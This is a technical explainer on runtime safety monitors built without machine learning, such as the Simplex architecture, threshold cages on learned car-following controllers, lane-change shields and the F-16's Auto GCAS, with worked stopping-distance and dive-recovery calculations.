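# Safety monitors for AI built without machine learning: software checks, physical models, symbolic rules and hardware

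## What a safety cage is and what it is built from

A safety cage is a set of mechanisms placed around one component of a machine to limit the harm it can cause, without improving the component itself. Usually nobody can fully verify the component's behaviour in advance, as with a neural network that plans a car's path. While the machine runs, the cage checks the component's inputs, its commands or the machine's resulting motion, and switches control to something simpler when a check fails.

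The idea of a safety cage does not depend on machine learning. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient request more morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole must be safe whatever the patient does. An engineer working with a neural network is in much the same position.

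A cage's own parts can learn too. Many do not, and consist of ordinary program code, physical models, written rules or electronics.

### The parts and one control cycle

The primary function is the component that the safety cage guards. A monitor checks inputs, outputs or the machine's state against a safety condition. The fallback is a simpler controller or action that takes over when the monitor signals danger. The decision logic selects which command reaches the machine, which can be the primary function's own, a corrected version of it, or the fallback's. The fallback steers the machine towards a safe state, a condition it can hold without unacceptable risk. For a car, this is usually standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers may use a holding circle in clear air.

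All of this happens inside a control cycle, one round of reading sensors, computing a command and sending it to the motors or brakes. Suppose a car runs ten cycles a second, travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary object 80 m ahead, and needs 50 m to stop. A laser scanner measures the distance and wheel sensors measure the speed. The primary function, a neural network working from a camera, outputs a command to hold the speed. The monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after one more cycle at that speed. It could, because 78 m would remain, so the decision logic passes the command on unchanged. Fifteen cycles later the object is 50 m away, and one more cycle at 20 m/s would leave 48 m. The check fails, so the decision logic discards the network's command and the fallback applies the brakes.

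*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such designs, describes the same cycle in terms of a desired command, which comes from the primary function, and an actual command, which goes to the machine. The cage computes the actual command from the desired one. It must keep the machine within its safety limits and, subject to that, should change the command as little as possible. It can therefore adjust a command instead of switching fully to the fallback. For example, if the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the largest safe value is 0.5 m/s², the cage can send 0.5 m/s².

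Designers also have to decide whether the monitor tests each command before execution or watches what the commands do to the machine. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that watching the machine leaves the primary function the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment. This works only where the machine's state changes slowly enough for the monitor to catch a bad trend in time.

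In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the primary function gets control back as soon as the machine is in a safe condition again. In a latched design, the fallback stays in control until a stated release condition holds. They also distinguish a recovery controller, which only gets the machine out of danger, from a reversionary controller, which finishes the rest of the job more slowly or less comfortably.

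### How early the monitor must act

The 50 m in the example is the sum of two distances. Suppose the brakes take effect 0.5 s after the dangerous reading and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

A monitor that triggers braking only at 45 m is therefore too late, even if it detects the object correctly and the brakes work perfectly. The car travels 10 m during the delay, brakes over the remaining 35 m, and hits the object at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The distance needed to stop rises quickly with speed. At 30 m/s the same car needs 105 m, of which 15 m is the delay and 90 m is braking.

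Hobbs and colleagues give a starker example: a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no safety rule because it has not yet hit the wall, but no command can prevent the crash. They distinguish the states that satisfy the safety rule now from a smaller set, the safe envelope, in which the controller can keep satisfying it from then on. The monitor has to keep the system inside this envelope. The envelope's edge depends on the fallback as much as on the hazard, so weaker brakes shrink the envelope even if the road and the obstacle stay the same.

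Engineers can compute the envelope beforehand and store it, so that the check at run time is a quick lookup or a short formula like the one above. For machines with many variables, this calculation may become intractable, and the methods that do work tend to produce an envelope much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback in every cycle. For a car, it starts from the current state, applies full braking in the model, and checks whether the simulated car stops in time. This handles changing surroundings better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction can become less accurate the longer the simulated manoeuvre runs.

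A monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. A missed hazard is a dangerous situation in which the monitor did not step in, or stepped in too late to help. A false alarm is an intervention in a situation that was not dangerous. Each is easy to reduce by allowing more of the other. For example, a cautious designer might assume a slippery road, on which the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s². Stopping then takes 10 m plus 80 m, so the designer sets the threshold at 90 m. On a dry road, the car will brake 40 m before it has to, often for objects that would have moved away or that the network was about to slow down for anyway.

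Winther and Fredriksen regard needless interventions as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, and a much easier one to manage. This seems right for a chemical plant that shuts down unnecessarily. Reliability and safety are harder to separate when a car brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry behind it, because the braking could cause a collision.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which its originator, Sha, explains with a sorting example. A programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one too complicated to prove correct. Both run, each in its own virtual machine. A small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the same code checks in one pass that the list is in order, while a timer enforces the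 deadline. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program's output is used instead. The result is therefore always correct and usually fast. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the fast program works, and Sha remarks that a human could do the sorting.

Moving machines are harder to check, because often no quick test can establish whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore treats a command as safe to execute, even if it might not be correct, as long as it leaves the machine in a state that the simple controller can still handle.

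In each cycle, a high-performance controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts the state that would follow and checks whether it lies in the region where the simple, trusted controller can keep the machine stable. If it does, the switch lets the command through, even if the command is odd or wasteful. If the state might lie outside the region, the switch rejects the command and gives control to the simple controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes the benefit of combining two algorithms as keeping the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

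Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for that aircraft. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an equivalent pairing for a self-driving car. A learned motion planner aims for comfort and progress, and a second controller follows a fixed rule that is proven safe in certain situations.

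Sha lists three conditions that the design depends on and that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly under every fault that the designers have assumed. Winther and Fredriksen add that the monitor must hand over control before the machine enters an unsafe state. If a car is already 35 m from a wall at 20 m/s when the fallback takes over, the fallback cannot prevent a crash, however carefully engineers verified it.

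Later work has loosened and extended the scheme. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the fallback before use and relies on checks at run time instead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models, with a verified controller ready to take over.

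### Other names for the same arrangement

Engineers in separate fields have reinvented the idea several times, and each name carries a slightly different emphasis.

"Safety bag" is an old term, familiar from the railway control system ELEKTRA, where a rule-based program checks commands. Winther and Fredriksen use it for any architecture that prevents an AI failure from putting the system into a hazardous state. The term emphasizes containment, while "Simplex" emphasizes the pairing of two contrasting controllers, one complex and one simple.

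The term "safety cage" comes from automotive work. *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011) dealt with ISO 26262, then a forthcoming safety standard for car electronics. Driver-assistance systems relied on complex algorithms that could be very difficult or even impossible to certify. Heckemann and colleagues proposed "adaptive software safety cages" as part of a reference architecture that engineers could formally verify, so that the control software inside would need to meet lower safety requirements. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) recommended cages for neural networks after a literature review and a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) also uses the term, and credits Sha with the Simplex architecture.

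In aerospace the usual term is "run-time assurance", which highlights that engineers obtain part of their assurance during operation rather than all of it at the design stage. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation of work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, traces the approach to the Simplex work of Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s.

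The term "doer/checker", common in writing on self-driving cars, emphasises the division of labour between a doer that may be complicated and fallible and a checker that has to be simple and dependable. A checker that can only reject the doer's output still leaves a car moving at 20 m/s, so the system also needs a fallback, which is easy to forget because the term barely suggests one.

### Four families of non-learning tools

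Software checks are the simplest kind of monitor. They test whether a number is in range, whether a message arrived on time, or whether two sensors agree. One of the simplest is a clamp, which limits a command to an allowed range. If the range runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration) and the network sends 3, the clamp sends 1. A clamp doesn't use any information about the road, so it can't catch a command that is within range but wrong for the moment.

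Physical and geometric models, such as the stopping-distance formula, supply that knowledge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a more complex model. A program computes all the places the car could occupy over a short time if it carried out the learned controller's command, and represents them as rectangles. It does the same for another vehicle, assuming that vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If the car's rectangles overlap an obstacle or the other vehicle's rectangles, a safety controller takes over. The check depends heavily on the assumption about the other vehicle, since a vehicle that swerves leaves the area where the model placed it.

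Symbolic rules and logic can express requirements that have little to do with distance. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, gives "Always stop in front of a stop sign" as an example of rule-based programming, which belongs to this family. A program combines the rule with facts such as "stop sign ahead" and "speed above zero" to derive that driving on is forbidden. Logics with operators for time can also express requirements such as an order of events or a deadline.

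Hardware can enforce a limit outside the computer that runs the primary function, or protect the checks from that computer's faults. Sha and his collaborators planned to put the trusted controller directly into a programmable chip, generating the circuit from a verified specification. The controller would run without an operating system, so operating-system faults could not affect it. The chip makes it more likely that the safety condition still applies after the main software has crashed, but it does not improve the condition itself.

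### Why engineers keep learning out of the cage

A cage can also contain learned monitors. The usual kind is an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input differs from the primary function's training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs. The network cannot give the right answer, so a detector that flags the image as unusual is useful.

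But Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones not always safe. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), deep networks also tend to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required. The detector may therefore miss a new kind of object that differs in some other respect. Engineers can estimate its error rate on novel examples held back from training, but they cannot test before deployment whether those examples resemble the new inputs it will receive.

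The specification of the stopping-distance check is a line of text that a reviewer can read and dispute, whereas the National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. The check's code may fit on a page. Borg and colleagues contrast this with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters, to which source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply. A trained network can also return the same output for the same input every time, but with the short program an engineer can work out from the text how it will treat an input that nobody has tried.

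A small cage is also easier to prove correct. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the main driving software attach a certificate to its decisions, a package of evidence that a monitor can check. The safety argument then rests on the monitor, the sensors and the actuators, and engineers can establish some essential guarantees by verifying these without verifying the perception software. Hobbs and colleagues add that the work of verifying a cage does not grow when the primary function becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it after each update to that function. They also ask "who checks the checker?", since a second cage around the first would need a third. Engineers usually stop adding cages when they reach a part small enough to verify outright.

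How much verification a part needs depends on its integrity level, a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously engineers must build a safety function and how rarely it may fail. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses SIL 1 to SIL 4, with 4 the strictest. Cars use ASIL A to D. Borg and colleagues explain that analysts assign an ASIL by combining how often a hazardous situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. Aviation grades run from E up to A. Sha describes an aircraft whose autopilot meets level A but takes commands from a guidance system that meets only level C, and the whole must still satisfy level A. Standards have their own rules for splitting such requirements between parts.

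For the strictest grades, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a target of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or roughly 114,000 years. Engineers would call a learned classifier with 99% accuracy excellent. The first figure is measured per hour and the second per answer, but the gap between them is still enormous, and testing alone cannot close it. A short program with a proof could meet the target.

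### What every non-learning check leaves out

The proof covers only the assumptions and rules that somebody wrote down. Suppose a car braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road needs 50 m to stop. If its brakes manage only half that deceleration, it needs 90 m, but a monitor with 5 m/s² fixed in its code will still report that 60 m is safe, even though the code has no bug. The same car may also run a red light even if its distance check works perfectly, because nobody gave the monitor a rule about lights.

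The other restriction is on the inputs. For a mobile robot in a factory, Ferreira and colleagues translate the goal "do not collide with a human" into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and its distance to any obstacle in the laser reading. This works because the laser measures the distance that the condition uses. The stop-sign rule, however, depends on another component to detect the sign, and in most cars that component is a neural network. If the network misses the sign, the rule never fires, and the primary function and its monitor fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

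Researchers disagree about how often designers can avoid this dependence. Winther and Fredriksen argue that a car can avoid collisions using laser or radar readings and simple rules, and keep its lane by following a cable under the road surface. By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues argue that detecting pedestrians in camera images takes a deep network, and that conditions written directly on raw sensor data can be too conservative or impossible to use. The cable would require digging up the roads to install it. The laser is a stronger example because it detects a solid object whether or not a network recognises it, but a rule that brakes for every reflection will also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

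## Threshold checks on a learned car-following controller

The simplest safety cage compares one or two measurements with fixed limits. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) adds such a cage to a neural network that controls a car's speed on a simulated highway. The car stays in one lane behind a single lead car, and the network operates only the accelerator and the brake. The cage consists of two checks on how close the lead car is.

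### Time headway and time to collision

Both checks use the gap to the lead car. Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, or the time the car needs to reach the lead car's current position. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the difference between the two cars' speeds. It gives the time until impact if both cars hold their speed.

Suppose a car follows 20 m behind another and both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, and a check on it alone would pass. But the headway is only 0.8 s, which leaves very little time to react if the lead car brakes. If the lead car then slows to 15 m/s while the gap is still 20 m, the time to collision falls to 2 s. The headway stays at 0.8 s because it doesn't depend on the lead car's speed, so a headway check gives the same result in this emergency as in steady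 driving.

### Three risk levels

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) gives the thresholds as formulas. Each check has three risk levels, and each level sets a minimum braking value on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

| Risk level | Time headway (TH) | Minimum braking | Time to collision (TTC) | Minimum braking |
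|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | above 1.6 s | 0 | above 2.5 s | 0 |
| Low | 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1.0 − 0.5 × TH | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5 × TTC |
| Medium | 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − TH | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2.0 − TTC |
| High | 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The car applies the largest of three braking levels, which are the headway check's minimum, the time-to-collision check's minimum and the network's output. The cage can therefore add braking but never reduce it, and it has no effect when the network's output already meets both minimums.

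In the example, a headway of 0.8 s requires braking of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. When the lead car slows to 15 m/s, the time to collision of 2 s requires only 0.25, so the headway check still determines the outcome. Under these formulas, the time-to-collision check never requires more braking than the headway check while the lead car is moving at least half as fast as the car behind it. The time-to-collision check matters when the car approaches something much slower. A car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 50 m away has a headway of 2 s, which requires no braking, but its time to collision is also 2 s, which requires 0.25.

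### Ten hours behind an erratic lead car

For the 2019 tests, Kuutti and colleagues recorded two hours of driving by the CarMaker simulator's built-in rule-based driver, which aimed for a headway of 2 s. They trained two networks to copy this driver's use of the pedals. One had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the other had a single layer of 10. They deliberately left the smaller network poorly tuned so that the cage would have mistakes to catch.

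Each set-up then drove for ten hours in five-minute episodes. The road surface ranged from dry to slippery, and about once an hour the lead car braked hard, at 3 to 6 m/s². The networks had trained only on dry roads and without such hard braking.

The larger network never crashed and never triggered the cage. The small network crashed six times without the cage. In two emergency stops that the paper plots, it began to slow down and then accelerated into the lead car. With the cage, the small network did not crash. The cage intervened in 360 control steps (14.4 s, or 0.04% of the driving time).

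This is encouraging, but ten hours contain only about ten emergency stops. A cage that failed in a quarter of such stops would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a crash.

The absence of false alarms with the larger network is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that network's headway never fell below 1.74 s and the headway check starts at 1.6 s. The simulator's own driver let its headway fall to 1.05 s without crashing, and at that headway the cage would have required nearly half of full braking. A competent controller that keeps a headway below 2 s could trigger this cage often.

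### Interventions as a training signal

Each time the monitor intervenes, it identifies a situation that the network handled badly and supplies a safer command. Kuutti and colleagues added these corrections to the small network's training data and trained the network further. In another ten hours of driving, the number of interventions fell from 360 to 198, and the smallest headway rose from 0.78 s to 1.15 s. A human expert could have labelled the mistakes instead, but that would have cost much more.

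In 2021, Kuutti and colleagues made the cage part of the training, this time using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was highest near a headway of 2 s, and the network lost 0.1 points at each time step in which it breached a threshold. Over 5,000 training episodes, a large network crashed 30 times without the cage and never with it. The caged network also reached its best performance sooner.

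The networks then drove 120 five-minute test episodes with the cage switched off. The large network avoided every collision, whether it had trained with or without the cage. Its smallest headway was 1.69 s after training with the cage and 1.53 s after training without it. A smaller network crashed in all 120 episodes after training without the cage, and in none after training with it.

The difference between 120 crashes and none measures the value of training with the cage. It doesn't show how well the cage catches mistakes, because the cage was switched off during the test. Kuutti and colleagues also trained the lead car to provoke collisions. The small network that had trained with the cage still avoided them, but its headway shrank considerably when the lead car was allowed to drive more slowly than it had in training.

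Results from simulated drones suggest that removing a cage after training is risky. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained networks to fly a drone in a figure of eight while a safety filter corrected dangerous commands. They deducted points for each correction according to its size. With a small deduction, the network learned to rely on the filter, scoring about 213 out of 250 with it on and 11 with it off. With a deduction 100 times larger, the average score was 211 either way, but the drone still broke its safety limits when the filter was off.

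Keeping the filter avoids this problem and may reduce performance only slightly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the best performance a network can reach within the safety limits, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

The timing of interventions also affects what a network learns from them. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied supervisors who take over when a learning system makes a mistake, and found that the system learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. If a robot drifts off its path towards a tree and the supervisor steps in just before impact, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. A network probably also learns less from a threshold cage that intervenes only at the last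 moment, although Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

### Choosing the thresholds

Kuutti and colleagues started from thresholds in earlier traffic research and tuned them to prevent collisions with as few needless interventions as possible. Other researchers use different thresholds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a time-to-collision threshold of 4 s and cites a range of 1.5 to 5 s. *SEIDM* (2026) describes a driving model that combines time to collision and headway into one risk score. Its time-to-collision limit of 2.7 s comes from a driving standard for commercial vehicles.

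No single limit on time to collision suits every situation, because the shortest safe value rises with the closing speed c. If the lead car holds its speed and the following car has the brakes from the earlier stopping-distance example (0.5 s delay, 5 m/s² deceleration), the same formula applies with c in place of the car's own speed. The following car then needs a gap of 0.5c + c²/(2 × 5). Dividing by c gives the shortest safe time to collision, 0.5 + c/10 seconds.

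The limit should therefore be 1.5 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 3 s at 25 m/s. On a slippery road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², it should be 2.5 s even at 10 m/s. On a dry road, a fixed limit of 2.5 s is a second early at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but half a second late when a car at 25 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. Kuutti's cage also brakes only gently when it first intervenes at 2.5 s.

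A monitor can instead calculate the limit from the situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe distance as the smallest gap at which the car can still avoid a collision if the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The calculation includes the reaction time and both cars' braking ability. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the car behind has the same brakes as before, and the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², the car behind needs 75 m to stop and the lead car needs 39 m. The gap must therefore be at least 36 m, a headway of about 1.4 s. If both cars brake equally well, a gap of 12.5 m, or 0.5 s, is enough.

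This removes some of the guesswork, but the monitor now needs data on how well another driver's car can brake. It also needs accurate positions and speeds, which Yan and colleagues took directly from the simulator rather than from sensors.

Delayed information also makes a safety cage more cautious. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which a car approached a crossing while its safety shield received delayed observations of another car. The shield prevented every collision, but longer delays made it intervene earlier and for longer.

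### Steering, sensor faults and traffic behind

Neither of Kuutti's checks covers steering. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 75 m behind the lead car, has a headway of 3 s, so it passes the headway check even if it is drifting out of its lane. It also passes the other check if the lead car isn't slower.

Faulty measurements are more troublesome because the cage's checks use headway and relative speed, which are also inputs to the network. If a sensor reports a gap of 45 m when the real gap is 20 m, both the network and the cage receive a headway of 1.8 s at 25 m/s. The network may then fail to brake, and the headway check will not intervene. Kuutti and colleagues left faulty measurements and steering to future work.

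The cage also brakes without checking for traffic behind. The simulation contained only two cars, so the tests couldn't measure the risk of a needless intervention causing a rear-end collision, which is one of the main dangers of a false alarm.

Traffic in other lanes causes further problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar time-to-collision rule on a simulated three-lane highway where other cars changed lanes at random. The rule made the car brake hard, brake normally or hold its speed, depending on the time left before a collision. Collisions still occurred, more often in heavier traffic. A learned module that predicted dangerous situations further ahead reduced collisions considerably but did not eliminate them.

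### Shields for lane changes

Later designs also check the neighbouring lane. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) built a shield for connected cars, which share their positions and speeds by radio. It enforces a headway of 0.5 s, at which Kuutti's cage already applies full braking, because connected cars are expected to follow one another more closely. When a car gets too close to the one ahead, the shield changes the car's speed only as much as needed to restore safety.

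Before a lane change, the shield checks the gaps to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the new lane. It calculates the rear gap from the speed of the car behind, since that car would have to brake. The shield keeps checking during the manoeuvre and steers the car back towards the centre of its original lane if a gap becomes too small.

Hegde and Bouroche tested the shield in 100 simulated episodes of cars merging onto a highway. The shielded cars had no crashes. Without the shield, the average number of crashes was 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The shield had little effect on average speed, which rose from 27.7 to 28.4 m/s in light traffic and fell from 27.3 to 26.5 m/s in moderate traffic.

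However, the conditions were favourable. All cars were connected, their sensors were accurate, and messages arrived without delay or loss. "Moderate" traffic meant four to eight cars, and Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic because it might leave too few chances for a safe lane change.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) tested a shield in busier simulated traffic with human-driven cars. The learned controller had to move a car into the next lane to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles driving close together. The shield blocked the lane change if the time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind in the new lane was under 2 s. Across three learning algorithms and four traffic levels, collisions fell to 0.1% of attempts or less. The cars abandoned 2.8% to 8.3% of attempts, including some that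 would have succeeded with a narrow margin.

Yin and colleagues also trained the controllers without a shield, using a penalty for a low time to collision instead. With the best of the three algorithms, more than 97.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 94.4% to 96.9% with the shield, but up to 1% of attempts ended in collisions. A car that abandons a lane change can usually try again later, so the shield's false alarms seem acceptable given that it avoids most of those collisions.

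## A flight-path model that keeps fighter aircraft off the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on the F-16 fighter. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft into a climb, and hands control back. Auto GCAS uses a physical model of the aircraft to predict whether a recovery would still succeed, whereas the cages on the simulated cars mostly compared a measurement with a limit. It guards a human pilot, but its calculation does not depend on who or what is flying.

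The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious. According to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### Predicting the recovery

The software first needs the aircraft's current state. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* lists the inputs as position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and gross weight. These come from equipment already on board, mainly satellite and inertial navigation.

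Next, the software simulates the recovery as if it began immediately. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a presentation by Skoog, the project's NASA manager, divides this prediction into three phases. In the delay phase, the aircraft continues on its present course while the command takes effect. In the manoeuvre phase, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, pressing the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. The last phase is a straight climb. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, available thrust and any weapons or fuel tanks under the wings.

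The software then looks up the ground ahead in a stored map of terrain heights. It scans a fan-shaped or circular area, sorts the points by distance, and keeps the highest at each distance. This produces a two-dimensional profile that is quick to compare with the predicted path. The profile is also conservative, because a hill at the edge of the fan counts as if it lay straight ahead.

Finally, the software adds a safety buffer to the terrain profile and checks whether the predicted recovery path touches it. If the path stays clear, the pilot keeps full control, even in a steep dive towards a mountain. If the path touches the buffer, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system prompts the pilot to act before the autopilot takes over.

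This is the Simplex architecture with a human as the complex controller and a single pre-planned manoeuvre as the simple one. Because there is only one manoeuvre, engineers can test it thoroughly in advance and pilots know what to expect. A single manoeuvre suits an agile fighter, but a heavier aircraft that climbs slowly may have to turn away from a mountain rather than climb over it. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes software that predicts three or five escape paths. The software waits until every path is predicted to hit the terrain, then flies the one with the longest time to impact.

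### One dive in numbers

Suppose an F-16 dives towards flat ground at a steady 200 m/s (about 390 knots). The delay and the roll together take 1 s, during which the aircraft continues in a straight line. The autopilot then pulls 5 g. Roughly 1 g of this offsets the aircraft's weight, leaving 4 g, or about 40 m/s², to bend the path upwards.

The aircraft then follows part of a circle with a radius of v²/a = 200²/40 = 1,000 m. In pulling out of a dive at angle γ, it loses 1,000 × (1 − cos γ) metres of height. With an assumed buffer of 50 m, the system has to act at these heights:

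| Dive angle | Lost in delay and roll | Lost in pull-up | Buffer | Height at which Auto GCAS acts | Height lost in 1.5 s of diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 17 m | 4 m | 50 m | 71 m | 26 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 50 m | 284 m | 150 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 500 m | 50 m | 723 m | 260 m |

In the 60° dive, a recovery begun at 800 m would bottom out 127 m above the ground, so the software does nothing. At 723 m the predicted path touches the buffer and the autopilot takes over. If the autopilot waited another 0.3 s, the aircraft would descend through the whole buffer and scrape the ground.

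No single trigger altitude would suit all three dives. A trigger at 284 m is right for the 30° dive but would be fatal in the 60° dive, while a trigger at 723 m would interrupt the 30° dive more than four seconds early. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS differs from earlier systems because it works from time to impact rather than altitude. Skoog's test team also measured safety in time, using "available reaction time", which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. Unlike a margin in metres, this can be compared directly between different dives.

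### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Skoog explains that doing no harm means manoeuvring only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what the ranking meant in practice. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is close by, or when the F-16 is flying too slowly to pull up safely. It must not interfere with landings, when the pilot descends to the ground deliberately. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

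Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, rank avoiding a nuisance above recovering the aircraft. Much of the reason is that pilots can switch the system off, and then it prevents no collisions. During development, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would make pilots do that. Earlier ground-collision systems had a milder form of the problem. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed those systems' limited success mainly on excessive nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore.

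The designers therefore needed to know when an intervention stops being a nuisance. They decided that Auto GCAS should act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and triggered an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. From the results, the researchers set a limit of 1.5 s, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time than that to spare is not a nuisance. Aviation Today (2018) explains that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the aircraft was would have reacted by then.

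In the 60° dive, the aircraft descends 260 m in 1.5 s. A recovery with no buffer would have to start at 673 m, so the system can act anywhere between 673 m and 933 m without crashing or annoying the pilot, and the 50 m buffer fits easily within that range. In the 5° dive, however, the aircraft descends only 26 m in 1.5 s, and the same buffer would trigger a recovery nearly three seconds before it was needed. Pilots who train at low level would constantly experience these early recoveries. Auto GCAS therefore has a normal mode and a second mode with the smallest possible buffers, which gives less protection but interrupts pilots less often.

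A recovery can also annoy a pilot by being too gentle. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) explains that pilots may see a weak intervention as unnecessary because they could have waited longer and pulled harder themselves. A late recovery therefore has to be hard, using the greatest command the aircraft's limits allow and passing just above the buffer.

### What the prediction depends on

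The 1.5 s window has to allow for every error in the calculation. Skoog's flight tests separately measured the errors due to the navigation system, the terrain data and the autopilot's imprecision.

If the map of ground heights puts a ridge 60 m too low, a flight path that appears to clear it by the required 50 m buffer would actually pass 10 m below its top, and the system would not detect the error. The map may also omit a recently built mast. A larger buffer would cover such errors but cause more nuisance interventions.

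Navigation errors are more complicated because a horizontal error becomes a height error on sloping ground. An error of 100 m hardly matters over a plain, but on a 45° mountainside it can make the ground appear 100 m lower than it is.

The model of the aircraft also has to be accurate. If the roll takes half a second longer than predicted in the 60° dive, the aircraft drops another 87 m and hits the ground. If a heavily loaded aircraft can pull only 4 g, the radius of its pull-up grows to 1,333 m and it needs 167 m more height. Skoog's tests therefore covered different loads under the wings, speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, and dives of up to 90°. The team simulated every run before flying it. They began with at least 4 s of reaction time and worked down to 3, 2 and then 1.5 s, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable.

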